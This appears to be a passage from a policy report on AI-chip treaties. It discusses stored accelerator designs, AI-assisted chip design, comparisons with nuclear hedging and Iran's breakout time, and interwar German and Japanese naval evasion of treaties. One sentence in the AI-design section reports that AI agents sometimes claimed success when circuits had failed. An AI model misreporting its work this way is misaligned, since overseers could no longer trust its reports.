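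Memory changes almost as often. A new generation of HBM now arrives every two to two and a half years, compared with four to five years for earlier kinds of memory, according to an industry manager whom TrendForce cites. TrendForce (2025) reports that the step from HBM3E to HBM4 doubled the width of the interface from 1,024 to 2,048 bits and the number of channels per stack from 16 to 32. To move a stored design from HBM3E to HBM4, engineers have to replace its memory interface, then redo the layout around the interface and the package underneath.

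The new combination also needs testing. TrendForce's *Manufacturers Anticipate Completion of NVIDIA’s HBM3e Verification by 1Q24* (2023) estimates that a memory maker needs two quarters to verify a new HBM product with its customer. A brand-new accelerator would also need this verification, so the stored design loses the time it would have saved by using its original memory.

Older memory stays on the market for a while after a new generation appears. In early 2026, TrendForce (2026) reported that Nvidia had increased its HBM3E orders even as suppliers were preparing HBM4. The memory a stored design was made for will therefore probably remain available for a few years.

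A treaty would change how quickly stored designs go out of date. Demand for AI chips drives the rapid turnover in memory, so a ban on those chips would remove most of the reason to develop a new generation of memory. A stored design's memory interface might then stay current for a decade, but there might be nobody making the memory it needs. Manufacturing processes would still keep changing as long as phone makers wanted better chips.

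If a design needs changing, lapsed software licences and departed staff also add to *r*. New engineers have to work out why a circuit contains an odd-looking workaround before they can safely change it. Weapons programmes have lost knowledge in a similar way.

Lost software may be less of a problem than it used to be, because AI can help write replacements. OpenAI reports that its team used AI to get three models running at high performance on the Jalapeño chip within two months, although the models weren't in the original plan for the chip. In selected parts of one model, the AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts. A state that had lost some of the programs for a stored chip might be able to replace them in a similar way, if it still had the AI.

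### Designs that can't be made and designs that aren't worth making

A design can no longer be made if the fab has scrapped the process it was designed for, or if nobody makes the memory or package parts it needs. Engineers can make it usable again by going back to the circuit code, but this makes *r* much longer. A design is outclassed if the fab could start making it tomorrow but the chip would do much less work than a newer one for the same electricity or money.

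Chip designs commonly become outclassed when number formats change. AI developers have moved to shorter numbers, which need less memory and simpler circuits. Nvidia built the H100 to calculate with 8-bit floating-point numbers, while Shan and colleagues compare Jalapeño and Rubin by their speed with 4-bit ones. An H100 can store a 4-bit model, but it has to expand the numbers before multiplying them, so it gains no speed from the shorter format. Adding 4-bit arithmetic would mean redesigning and reverifying the chip's main arithmetic circuits, so *r* wouldn't be much shorter than *D*.

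How long a stored chip design keeps a state ahead depends on how much better a rival's new design is. Shan and colleagues cite a 5.4-fold gain in performance per megawatt from Nvidia's Blackwell system to its successor, Rubin. Suppose a state makes its stored chip for 18 months while a rival designs a new one that does 5.4 times as much work, and both then produce chips at the same rate. The rival has more total computing power about four months after its production begins. If the new chip is only twice as good, the rival needs 18 months to catch up. A twofold gain may be closer to what many states would achieve, because Rubin's gain also came from a better manufacturing process and better memory, which a new design for an old fab would lack.

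The state with the reserve can, however, make the old chip at once while its engineers design a better one, then switch to the new one. Even an outclassed design is therefore useful, and if the treaty had removed everyone's AI chips, a five-year-old accelerator might be the best available.

To stop *r* from growing, a state has to refresh the reserve. Each time the fab issues a new PDK, engineers check the layout against it and fix whatever no longer passes. For each new memory generation, they fit a new interface, redo the layout and ideally make a few test chips. Between these jobs, they renew licences and rerun the old tests to check that the files still work on current computers. If a new layout takes 4 to 7 months and a new memory generation arrives every 24 to 30 months, layout alone occupies the team for between an eighth and a third of the time. It therefore makes more sense to keep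 a permanent team than to assemble a new one each time, but the team's work leaves traces that a locked archive would not.

### AI-assisted chip design

AI agents could greatly shorten *D*. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes an agent that took a simple processor from a 219-word description to a finished layout in 12 hours, without human help. The processor is about as fast as a budget laptop chip from 2011. Two months later, the second version of the system designed VerTQ, an accelerator for running language models, in 80 hours. It started from a research paper on a compression method that, as far as the team knew, nobody had yet put into hardware.

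VerTQ is small. The company mapped it to an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be rewired after manufacture, and estimates that it would cover 5.7 square millimetres on a 16-nanometre process. The processor in a leading accelerator is about 150 times that size. The agent also tested VerTQ only on very short texts, for lack of simulation servers.

Other teams report similar speeds on similarly modest chips. Hsu (2026) took a small processor from a written description to a layout in 2 hours and 34 minutes, using one workstation and a consumer AI subscription. The company Architect Labs says its system produced an accelerator called Redwood, along with its firmware and drivers, in under two weeks. Peddie points out in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon* that Redwood is still a prototype running on an FPGA, and R&D World adds that two human architects drafted the specification.

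Some of these designs have gone to a fab. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person directing AI agents went from nothing to tape-out on a shared manufacturing run in five weeks of evenings and weekends. *From Prompts to Silicon* (2026) reports on a student competition that led to eleven designs passing their physical checks and being sent for fabrication, but it cautions that this doesn't amount to an AI autonomously designing a correct chip. Passing those checks means a fab can print the layout, but the chip may still do the wrong thing.

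Checking that a chip works correctly takes up most of a normal design schedule, and AI's measured results are weaker there. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Design of a Post-Quantum Cryptographic Accelerator*, logged 232 tasks in which an AI agent helped build an encryption circuit on an FPGA. The agent succeeded in 85% of documentation tasks but only 53% of synthesis and optimisation tasks and 50% of tasks that involved getting the hardware to run. Park and colleagues think it did worst where the cause of a fault lay in the physical device and didn't appear in any file the agent could read. One serious error passed the entire standard test suite, and the team found it only by running huge numbers of random cases. The logs end in June 2026, and AI models have improved since.

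*The Era of Vibe Tapeout* (Yoshioka, 2026) comes closest to comparing *r* and *D* directly. Yoshioka had AI agents design an analogue-to-digital converter, a circuit that turns a voltage into a number, for a 130-nanometre process. One agent received a cleaned-up description of an existing 65-nanometre design, without the layout itself, and finished in 18.9 hours with no outside help. A second agent had no earlier design but followed a prescribed procedure. It took 26.8 hours and needed help from a stronger model. A third had only the specification and never met it, despite advice from a human. The agent with the old design also produced by far the smallest circuit, chiefly because it could copy the arrangement of the parts.

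The experiment used only one agent per condition, and a converter is a tiny fraction of an accelerator. Still, the experiment suggests that a stored design remains useful when AI does the work, even after a change of manufacturing process. The old design saved only about eight hours, though, so this advantage may come to matter little. Yoshioka also found that agents sometimes reported success when the circuit had failed, so someone had to check their results independently.

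There is little evidence from full-size accelerators. *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026), a survey from November, finds few evaluations on such chips and calls the transfer of these methods to them largely untested. Jalapeño is the best available case. OpenAI gives its models part of the credit for the chip's nine-month schedule, and Shan and colleagues report that AI help cut the area of two main circuit blocks by 8% and 10%. According to Business Insider's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations*, the time saved came to weeks. Cadence and Synopsys told Bajarin (*Agentic EDA and the Next Revenue Layer in Chip Design*, 2026) that, as of June 2026, most of their customers were still evaluating AI design agents and hadn't put them into full production.

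The model partly supports the argument that if *D* keeps falling, a reserve will soon be worth very little, and so will a ban on reserves. With *F* = 6 and *r* = 4, a fall in *D* from 24 months to 9 cuts the saving from 18 months to 3, and at 6 months there is no saving. Even a perfectly enforced ban could only take this saving away, so the ban's value falls at the same rate, and searching a country for files that its engineers could recreate in a few weeks would make little sense.

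But the argument holds only for designs that have never been made into chips. If a new chip fails in silicon, faster design doesn't shorten the time needed to make masks and wafers for the next attempt. Suppose AI cut *D* to 2 months, the fab was already running and a failed first chip added 9 months. A ready-to-use stored design that had already worked in silicon would save 11 months. AI may reduce the number of failures, but surveys don't yet show an improvement in first-silicon success rates. As *D* falls, more of a reserve's value will come from the record of what worked in silicon.

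AI also shortens *r*. An agent that can redo a layout in days lets a small team keep a reserve up to date at low cost, with less for outsiders to notice. The reserve might then stay usable for decades instead of a few years, though it wouldn't save any more time if the fab is the slow part.

This assumes that the departing state can still run the AI. The agents in these experiments mostly depend on large commercial models, which run on the accelerators that a treaty would limit. If the treaty had removed most of those chips or restricted the models, design might slow to roughly its old pace, and a finished layout would regain much of its value.

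## How far does the comparison with nuclear hedging hold?

A state that pays engineers to keep an accelerator design current while a treaty bars anyone from making the chip is doing something close to what nuclear scholars call hedging. Some conclusions from their more than twenty years of research on hedging apply to chips. Others would mislead, because a fab needs a finished layout before it can start work, whereas a country can enrich uranium for a bomb it hasn't yet designed.

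### Latency needs no intention

In the 1960s, experts feared that dozens of states would acquire nuclear weapons, but most of those states never did. In *Never Say Never Again* (2002), Ariel Levite, an Israeli scholar and former nuclear official, partly explained this by nuclear hedging, a national strategy between pursuing weapons and giving them up. A state that hedges keeps, or appears to keep, a workable option to acquire nuclear weapons with its own technology within several weeks to a few years.

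Nuclear latency is the capacity to build nuclear weapons. Eisenstadt (2023), in *Iran's Nuclear Hedging Strategy*, describes hedging as latency plus intent. A country that enriches uranium for its power stations has latency even if nobody in its government has ever considered a bomb. Carlson (2015), in *"Peaceful" Nuclear Programs and the Problem of Nuclear Latency*, adds that the two differ in timing. A country with only latency could have weapons in some years' time, while a hedging state has already shortened the wait by working on parts of the weapon or on missiles to carry it.

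A chip company keeps its old layouts, circuit code and test files to support customers, trace faults and reuse circuits in later products. This archive gives the company's home state latent capacity. It becomes a hedge when the state keeps it to restart production later, for instance by ordering the company to preserve the files after a ban. The files may be identical in both cases. Updating them is better evidence of hedging than having them, because a company that can't sell a chip has little commercial reason to adapt the design to each new manufacturing process.

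Even maintaining archived chip designs and design tools can have an innocent explanation, such as a company's hope that the ban will soon end. Levite (2019), in *Nuclear Hedging and Latency*, argues that intelligence estimates and later studies often attributed a determination to build nuclear weapons to states that had little or none, largely because analysts didn't seriously consider other motives. Analysts of a chip treaty could easily make the same mistake, since every large chip company would have an archive of designs.

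### Three kinds of hedging

Narang (2017), in *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, treats hedging as one of four routes to the bomb, alongside sprinting openly, hiding the programme, and pursuing it under a major power's protection. Narang's later book, *Seeking the Bomb*, divides hedging into three kinds. Shaw (2022), in *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy*, explains these through a series of questions about the state's position.

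A technical hedger is a state that faces no acute security threat but develops the relevant technology and leaves open the option of building the bomb, without saying so. An insurance hedger faces such a threat and has a great power's formal promise of protection, but prepares to move quickly in case the promise fails. A hard hedger is a threatened state with no protector whose politicians haven't agreed on whether to build the bomb. MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear* gives Argentina and Brazil as examples of technical hedgers, Japan and Germany as insurance hedgers, and Sweden and Switzerland as hard hedgers.

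Narang's categories of nuclear hedger suggest why different states might keep chip designs. A government that subsidises accelerator design as industrial policy would resemble a technical hedger. One that relies on an ally for computing power, and keeps chip layouts in case the ally cuts it off, would resemble an insurance hedger. A hard hedger would be a state that fears a rival's AI programme, has no ally to supply it with chips and is divided at home over whether to leave the treaty. A firm promise of access to an ally's data centres might persuade an insurance hedger to stop updating its stored designs, but a hard hedger has no ally to make that promise.

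Japan shows how hard it is to establish intent. It separates plutonium from spent reactor fuel and has a space programme whose rocket technology could help it build missiles. Narang classes it as an insurance hedger because its leaders have hinted at building nuclear weapons whenever their security worsened, and each time the United States has renewed its promise of protection. But *Exploring Nuclear Latency* (Pilat 2014), a workshop report, records one participant's view that Japan never decided to develop nuclear weapons and pursued the technology for industry and prestige. Japan's plutonium and rockets are consistent with either account. Carlson considers it simplistic to describe Japan as "just a screwdriver turn away" from the bomb, since it would still need a weapon and a suitable way to deliver it.

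Iran's case is clearer, because it once had an active weapons programme. According to Eisenstadt, Iran ran a secret crash programme from 1999 to 2003, then largely stopped its weapons work after outsiders exposed the programme and the United States invaded Iraq. It kept enriching uranium, partly in secret, and settled into hedging after it was exposed again in 2009. Levite told the Israeli newspaper Calcalist that Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei had let Iran reach the threshold of a weapon but not cross it, and that this limit might disappear under new leaders.

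### How analysts calculated Iran's breakout time

For Iran, breakout time meant the time its declared plants would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% of the isotope uranium-235, and weapons-grade uranium contains about 90%. Centrifuges raise the share step by step, and engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). In simplified form,

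breakout time = *W*/*C*,

where *W* is the separative work still needed for one bomb's worth of uranium and *C* is the work that the centrifuges can do in a year.

*W* is about 5,000 SWU for a country starting from natural uranium. It is much smaller for a country with a stock of low-enriched uranium, because enriching to 3.67%, a typical level for power stations, takes roughly three quarters of the work. Before the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran had several tonnes of low-enriched uranium, so it needed only about 1,250 SWU more for a first bomb. It was running about 10,000 centrifuges at roughly 0.8 SWU a year each, or 8,000 SWU a year in total. At that rate, the remaining work would have taken about two months, close to the Obama administration's estimate of two to three months.

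The deal changed both numbers by limiting Iran to 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, too little for one bomb even after further enrichment, and to about 5,000 SWU a year. With *W* and *C* both near 5,000, breakout time was about 12 months, which matches Carlson's figure. Carlson warned that the effect might not last. Iranian spokesmen had mentioned plans for a plant of one million SWU a year, which would cut the time to as little as two days once the deal's limits expired. Official estimates also allowed for practical delays, such as reconnecting centrifuges, but depended mostly on uranium stocks and centrifuges.

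Outsiders can no longer do this calculation with any confidence. Israeli and American strikes in June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged the three Iranian enrichment plants then known to be operating (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Iran has since kept International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors out of the bombed sites. In the quarter before November 2026, inspectors visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr.

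The IAEA's last estimate of Iran's highly enriched uranium, 440.9 kilograms, dates from 13 June 2025, as EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports. Nobody outside Iran can confirm how much remains or where it is. The IAEA also doesn't know the exact location of another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, that Iran declared the day before the first strikes, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

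A new war that began on 28 February 2026 brought further strikes on nuclear facilities (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). In June, the head of the IAEA expected inspections to resume under an interim US-Iran deal (Pandey, 2026, *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume*). Iran has still not allowed inspectors into the bombed sites.

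### What a breakout figure for chips would leave out

Iran's breakout figure covered only the production of fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that explodes. Eisenstadt points out that designing the weapon, shaping the uranium, making the explosives around it and assembling everything would take more time. Analysts concentrated on fissile material because producing it is traditionally the hardest part. Inspectors could also measure it, whereas the IAEA has only a limited mandate over weapons work that involves no nuclear material.

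The equivalent figure for chips would include fab output and memory supply but not design. The table compares the two cases part by part.

| Nuclear weapon | AI accelerator | Where the match is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon design | Signed-off layout | A layout fits only one fab's process |
| Fissile material and the plants that make it | Fab capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) | A fab can't make accelerators to store for later without breaking the treaty |
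| Shaping, explosives and assembly | Masks, packaging and testing | The fab needs masks before it can start, while a state can assemble the bomb last |
| Test explosion | First working silicon | A chip test is quiet and needs no test site |
| Missile or aircraft | Servers, data centre and power supply | A data centre has many lawful uses |

Leaving design time out of a breakout estimate causes a bigger error for chips than for bombs. Centrifuges produce the same uranium whatever the bomb looks like, so a state can design the weapon while they run. A fab cannot start making a chip until its layout is finished, so an estimate based only on fab capacity assumes that the state already has designs in reserve.

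The timeline model from the previous section shows the size of the error. If *m* is the time from tape-out to the first packaged chips, *N* the number of chips the state needs and *q* its monthly output, then with a reserve

breakout time = max(*r*, *F*) + *m* + *N*/*q*.

Suppose a state needs a million accelerators and its fab can make 450,000 a month. An estimate based only on factory capacity would be about two months. If the fab also needs 6 months to get ready, during which the state spends 4 months (*r*) updating its stored design, and masks, wafers and packaging then take another 6, the total is about 14 months. A state without a stored design that has to spend 24 months (*D*) designing a chip needs about 32 months.

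A weaker industry making 36,000 accelerators a month would need 28 months for production alone, and 40 months in total with a reserve or 58 without one. The reserve saves either industry 18 months, which more than halves the strong industry's breakout time but shortens the weak one's by less than a third. Real breakout times would be longer, because these totals assume full output from the first month and leave out the time needed to install the chips.

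### Scarce inputs and ageing designs

Confusing knowing how to build a bomb with having the fissile material has distorted estimates of how many states could build one. Sagan (2010), in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, traces one such error to a 2004 speech by Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA. ElBaradei cited estimates that 40 or more countries knew how to make nuclear weapons and could do so if they had the fissile material. Others repeated the number without the condition. Sagan also criticises an academic index that relied on general industrial measures and experience with research reactors. It gave Trinidad and Tobago more latent nuclear capacity in 2001 than North Korea, which tested a bomb five years later. Carlson counts only ten states without nuclear weapons that have shown they can enrich uranium or separate plutonium.

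A list of countries with good chip designers would similarly exaggerate breakout capacity, because few of them have an advanced fab or a maker of high-bandwidth memory. But skill in chip design is rarer than basic knowledge of nuclear weapons, and if a fab is already running, design may be the scarcest input. AI-assisted design could make the two cases more alike by making chip designs easy to produce while fabs and memory stay scarce.

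Chip designs lose more of their value with age than bomb designs do. A bomb built to a 1945 design would still destroy a city, and the design would work with suitable material from any plant. A chip layout goes out of date as fab processes and memory change, and even a usable one loses value when rivals have better chips.

People who maintain nuclear weapon designs or chip designs also lose their skills if they have nothing to do. Pilat argues that a state relying on the ability to rebuild its nuclear weapons would need staff and facilities that it "cannot simply" mothball, and that both would need regular exercise. Pilat also quotes a 2010 American policy that programs to extend the life of warheads would use only nuclear components based on previously tested designs. A state under a chip treaty would likewise prefer layouts that have already worked in silicon.

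### One bomb against many thousands of chips

Nuclear breakout estimates measure the time needed to build one bomb, because even a few could change the strategic situation. A single accelerator from a restarted fab would make no such difference, and a state may need hundreds of thousands. A breakout estimate for chips therefore depends on how many chips the state is assumed to need, and this assumption can affect the estimate more than the reserve does. For the weaker industry in the example, cutting the target from a million chips to 100,000 shortens production from 28 months to 3.

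Breaking out with stockpiled chip designs gives other states more warning than breaking out with a large enrichment plant. Carlson feared that a country with a very large plant could make material for a bomb before governments had finished discussing what to do. Manufacturing chips takes months even with a finished design, so other states would have time to respond after production began, as long as they could see the fabs.

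Eisenstadt distinguishes three ways to break out. In a "sneak-out", a state makes fissile material at a secret plant. In a "creep-out", it gradually expands production at inspected plants. In an overt breakout, it openly violates its obligations or leaves the treaty. Narang expects many future nuclear programmes to be secret, but sneak-out would be a poor model for chips if Koopmanschap and Barten are right that nobody can feasibly build a frontier fab covertly. The other two apply well to chips. A state could add fab and memory capacity for phones or licensed accelerators, keep a stored AI chip design up to date for the same manufacturing process, and then leave the treaty openly.

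### Who holds the capacity, and what it looks like

Some work on nuclear weapons has few innocent explanations. Carlson lists activities such as testing implosions, making high-flux neutron generators and developing warheads that survive re-entry into the atmosphere. Any one of them might have a civil purpose, but a combination may reveal a weapons programme. In chip design, even a combination of activities is ordinary, because companies that design phone chips use the same tools and kinds of engineers. An AI accelerator's layout looks different from a phone chip's, with large blocks for matrix calculations and wide memory interfaces, but that layout is also lawful under a treaty that allows monitored production.

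According to Carlson, the only visible sign of nuclear hedging may be an enrichment or plutonium programme with no clear civil justification. The closest equivalent for chips would be a government-funded team that keeps redesigning an accelerator nobody is allowed to make. This sign would exist only if the treaty had stopped production, and outsiders would notice it only if they knew what the team was working on.

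Governments run or closely supervise most of the facilities behind nuclear latency. Participants in the workshop that Pilat describes couldn't agree on whether companies could have latent capacity. With chips, companies hold much of the latent capacity, whether or not their governments have ever considered breakout. A company and its government could also want different things. The company might want to delete an archive that was expensive to protect, or keep one that its government wanted deleted.

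Levite's definition requires a country to have its own technical capacity, which is hard to achieve for chips. An archive of H100 files would not by itself enable the United States to make the chips domestically, because production also depends on Taiwan and South Korea. A slower chip that a country could make entirely on its own territory would fit the definition better.

### Which conclusions carry over

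The distinction between latency and hedging applies fully to chip designs. Treating every stored layout as evidence of bad faith would put every state with a large chip company under suspicion, and would probably fail to identify the few that were preparing to leave the treaty. Pilat notes that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows both latency and hedging, and one workshop participant thought that states would not have accepted it otherwise. Negotiators of a chip treaty would probably face the same pressure to allow both.

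Iran's case also supports limiting production. The 2015 deal lengthened Iran's breakout time from a few months to about a year by reducing its uranium stocks and enrichment capacity, even though its scientists kept their knowledge. A chip treaty could lengthen breakout time by closing fabs or reducing memory production capacity, even if every design survived. The longer breakout time would last only as long as the limits did, and other states would need inspectors or satellites to know whether the limits still held.

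Estimates of nuclear breakout time usually leave out weapon design. Leaving out design for chips would give the same breakout time to a state with a proven layout and to one with two years of design work left. The threshold of a single unit and the fear of a breakout within days don't carry over to chips either. A reserve of chip designs also needs regular upkeep, whereas a nuclear hedger can rely on an old weapon design for decades.

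## What happened when earlier agreements limited weapons but left designs in place?

The Treaty of Versailles, signed in 1919, forbade Germany to build or buy submarines. In June 1935 a shipyard in Kiel delivered a new one, less than five months after laying its keel. For much of the time between 1919 and 1935, German engineers had been designing submarines at an office in the Netherlands, which the German navy partly funded. That office is the closest historical parallel to a design reserve. A second case is interwar Japan, whose navy built lawful ships that it could later convert into aircraft carriers. Nuclear treaties are a third, because some of them tried to govern the designs themselves.

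### Germany's submarine designers in The Hague

According to *Die deutschen Uboot-Konstruktionsbüros* (Rössler, 1997), a history of Germany's submarine design offices, the victorious powers took the ban on building submarines to cover designing them as well. By mid-1919 the navy and the shipyards had closed these offices and destroyed many of the drawings, but the engineers were still there. That July a former naval officer, Ulrich Blum, suggested that the arms maker Krupp set up an office to draw submarine plans and sell them abroad through middlemen. Krupp turned the idea down for the time being but kept its submarine designers employed.

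In 1920, with the navy's approval, two shipyards sold Japan the plans of two wartime submarines, and German engineers went to Japan to advise on building from the plans. An Argentine plan for ten submarines was never carried out, but it led three German shipyards to found a joint design company in July 1922. They gave it a Dutch name, Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw (IvS, "engineering office for shipbuilding"), and meant to register it in the Netherlands to get around the treaty. The Dutch government refused to register a company with German managers, but a lawyer in The Hague eventually registered it under his own name, and ten staff moved there in the summer of 1925. The German navy put a million Reichsmarks from a secret fund towards the first big order, two submarines for Turkey. It also took a 28% share in IvS through a sham accounting firm in Berlin.

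In 1926 the naval command chose the submarines it would build if Germany mobilised. It wanted types that shipyards could start at once and finish quickly, so it picked three designs from 1917 and 1918. Hardly any papers survived for one of them, the UG, so the navy had IvS design it again and test it by having one built in a friendly country. A Spanish industrialist agreed to build it. The construction was very expensive, and the engineers had to change the design several times. Destroying the drawings had delayed the navy and cost it money, but the designers could replace them.

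A secret office in Berlin settled the main features of a smaller submarine, which later became the Type II, and IvS worked out the plans. A shipyard in Turku, Finland, built the prototype, CV 707. The German navy later outlined a history of its rearmament, and prosecutors read the outline aloud at the Nuremberg trial. In the transcript reproduced by PHDN (1945), a French history website, the outline lists the Finnish boat next to "preparation for rapid assembly" and the training of submarine crews in Spain and Finland.

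Early in 1934 the Kiel shipyard Deutsche Werke opened an office to prepare construction and make workshop drawings for the first Type II boats. Experienced IvS engineers gradually came home to help. Erich Raeder, then the navy's commander, testified at Nuremberg that the navy had work done on submarine parts in 1934 and 1935, some of it abroad, according to the transcript published by Harvard's Nuremberg Trials Project. According to an unsigned account on the website Cartalana, the navy had stockpiled enough materials and components by autumn 1934 to start building, but Hitler withheld approval until 1 February 1935. Deutsche Werke then quickly built the first boat, U-1, which had the same length and displacement as the Finnish prototype.

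| | CV 707, built in Turku | U-1, built in Kiel |
|---|---|---|
| Order | 9 October 1930 | 2 February 1935 |
| Keel laid | 7 March 1931 | 11 February 1935 |
| Launch | 10 May 1933 | 15 June 1935 |
| Entry into service | 30 April 1934 | 29 June 1935 |
| Time from keel to service | 38 months | 4½ months |

### How much the designs contributed

The table exaggerates what a stored design can do on its own. The workers in Kiel already had the parts, and their government wanted the work done quickly, while the yard in Turku was building a prototype with no confirmed buyer. Germany had also kept its shipyards and engine makers, which could legally work on other ships throughout the ban.

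As a rough estimate, the stored parts and workshop drawings saved the navy perhaps six to nine months. They took most of 1934 to prepare, so if the navy had started 1935 with only the IvS plans, U-1 might not have entered service until around the beginning of 1936. Without any plans or prototype, the navy would also have had to do some of the work done in Finland from 1930 to 1934, which could easily have taken another year or two even if rushed.

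Unlike drawings, the foreign prototypes showed which parts of a design failed at sea and gave German crews a submarine to practise on. For a chip design, the equivalent of a prototype would be the first working chip. A state might get one during a treaty by sending its layout to a fab in a country that hadn't joined. That would be harder than finding a shipyard was in 1930, because so few countries can make advanced chips. A treaty that included all of them would close off this route.

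Designs alone did not give Germany a new fleet. *Germany's Infringements of the Naval Clauses of the Treaty of Versailles* (2016), an appendix to the book *Hitler's Strategy*, concludes that all the navy's breaches up to the end of 1934 had done little to create a new navy. According to the navy's own secret history, compiled in 1937, soldiers and technicians created the first condition for rearmament. But its preface, also reproduced by PHDN, calls the political and financial backing that came with Hitler "even more important". A naval officer writing in 1937 had good reason to flatter Hitler, but the dates support the claim. IvS designed submarines for more than a decade, and Germany built none at home until its government decided to.

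### What the inspectors and the newspapers knew

Allied inspectors had little chance of finding the design work because their authority covered Germany but not the Netherlands. The control commissions also stopped work in January 1927, before the yards in Spain and Finland had built their prototypes. According to PHDN's record, an American prosecutor at Nuremberg said the Germans had argued that the treaty forbade rearming in Germany but not in the Netherlands, Spain or Finland.

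Inspectors had doubts even while they were in Germany. Raeder recalled an officer of the commission remarking, on leaving Kiel in 1925, that the Germans had "not said a single true word" but had lied so cleverly that he might have believed them. Raeder told this story as a defendant who wanted the breaches to seem trivial, and the officer had dealt mainly with guns. In September 1933 the navy listed its treaty breaches for its own use, so that document is more reliable evidence. The remark beside submarine parts is "Difficult to detect. If necessary can be denied."

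Press reports and rumours revealed more than the inspectors did. A 1939 newspaper article in New Zealand's Papers Past archive recalls suspicions that the Spanish and Finnish submarines were "pattern boats", meant to test new types and to show how quickly German yards could assemble copies. The official explanation for large diesel orders placed with German engine makers was new coastal shipping. Rössler reports that a *New York Times* story about the link between IvS and the navy caused such a stir that the navy decided in December 1934 to give up its share in the company.

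By the next spring Germany was no longer trying to hide the submarines. The Evening Post's *German Submarines* (1935) reported in April that small coastal boats were already under construction. Germany had announced this to put pressure on Britain before their naval talks. On 18 June 1935, three days after the launch of U-1, the two countries signed an agreement that let Germany have submarines. By late September Germany had a flotilla of six.

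The secrecy had therefore mattered during the design work and the collection of parts, but not during production. A state with a reserve of chip designs could likewise prepare in secret, which is easy, and then announce the manufacturing because that is not easy to hide.

### Japanese ships designed for conversion

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the total tonnage of aircraft carriers that Japan could own. Support ships such as submarine tenders, which supply and repair submarines, didn't count towards the limit. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 defined these exempt ships more precisely. They could have at most four guns larger than 3 inches, could not be designed for more than 20 knots, and could not carry equipment for landing aircraft. If they launched aircraft, they could operate no more than three.

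Japan completed the tender *Taigei* in 1934. The US Division of Naval Intelligence's *Submarine Tenders* (1943) describes a 10,000-ton ship with four 5-inch guns, a top speed of 20 knots and three seaplanes. The number of guns, the speed and the number of seaplanes were all at the treaty limit for exempt ships. Japan planned from the start to convert the ship into a carrier. It ordered two more convertible tenders, *Tsurugisaki* and *Takasaki*, under its 1934 programme. Their design speed of 29 knots was far above the 20-knot limit, but the treaties lapsed at the end of 1936, before either ship entered service.

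The tenders were lawful as long as Japan did not convert them. In each one, Japan had a large hull in reserve, already afloat, and a plan to convert it. Germany did something similar with merchant ships. According to PHDN, when the ships were built, the navy was already planning how to turn them into armed cruisers.

The conversions took longer than Japan had hoped. Work on *Tsurugisaki* began in November 1940 and took about a year. According to Navypedia, an online reference on warships, *Tsurugisaki* and *Takasaki* needed more rebuilding than Japan had planned before the war. Their diesel engines had proved unsatisfactory, so the yards replaced them with destroyer-type steam turbines.

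Japan's quick conversions of ships into aircraft carriers had "discouraging" results, according to an American history of carriers hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. *Taigei* entered the shipyard in December 1941 and left as the carrier *Ryuho* almost a year later. Its weak structure needed strengthening, and American bombers hit it in April 1942 during the work. The finished carrier held only 31 aircraft.

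A year was still much less time than Japan needed to build a new carrier. *Shokaku*, a much larger ship, took more than three and a half years from keel laying to service. The conversion delays came mostly from parts that nobody had tested in their second role. The diesels were a problem for the tenders too, but engines mattered far more on a carrier, which had to steam at high speed to launch aircraft.

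Foreign observers could see and measure the tenders, but not the intention behind them. The American intelligence sheet from June 1943 still lists *Taigei* as a submarine tender, about seven months after it had entered service as the carrier *Ryuho*. Nobody could inspect a Japanese shipyard during the war, so the mistake is weak evidence of what peacetime inspectors would have noticed.

The closest chip equivalent of a convertible tender is a fab that makes phone chips on a process also suited to AI accelerators and keeps an accelerator layout in reserve. Japan's experience suggests that a state should expect delays unless it has tried the conversion before.

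### Where nuclear treaties drew the line

Nuclear agreements have mostly concentrated on uranium and plutonium and left designs alone. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out that these materials are unusually easy to track because they are rare and radioactive, and that designing and assembling a bomb is easier than obtaining them. Treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) limited missiles, bombers and deployed warheads, but both countries kept their design laboratories.

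The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) forbids states without nuclear weapons to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" them, but doesn't define manufacture. During the negotiations Sweden's delegate, Alva Myrdal, pointed out that a ban on the final act of manufacture would come late in a long chain of decisions. In July 1968 the American arms control director, William Foster, gave the Senate his government's interpretation. He said that building a prototype would count as manufacture, as would producing components that could only be used in a nuclear explosive, but that enriching uranium under inspection for peaceful purposes would not.

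Foster offered no complete definition of "manufacture" and didn't say whether a drawing could count. His test was the purpose of an activity, so design work clearly aimed at acquiring a bomb might well be a breach. But inspectors can't weigh or measure a design file, and they need other evidence to prove its purpose. The NPT's ban applies much later in a weapon's development than the one at Versailles, where the victors included design in the ban on construction. The NPT also forbids non-nuclear-weapon states to seek or receive help with manufacture, so a government that buys a weapon design from abroad is in a weaker legal position than one whose own physicists draw it.

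### The Khan network's files

Libya bought a warhead design from the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer who sold centrifuge technology to several countries. Around the end of 2001 it received drawings and instructions for a Chinese warhead of the 1960s. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in December 2003 and handed over the documents a few weeks later. It hadn't started to build the weapon. The design was of little use without fissile material, and Libya's centrifuge programme was still far from producing any.

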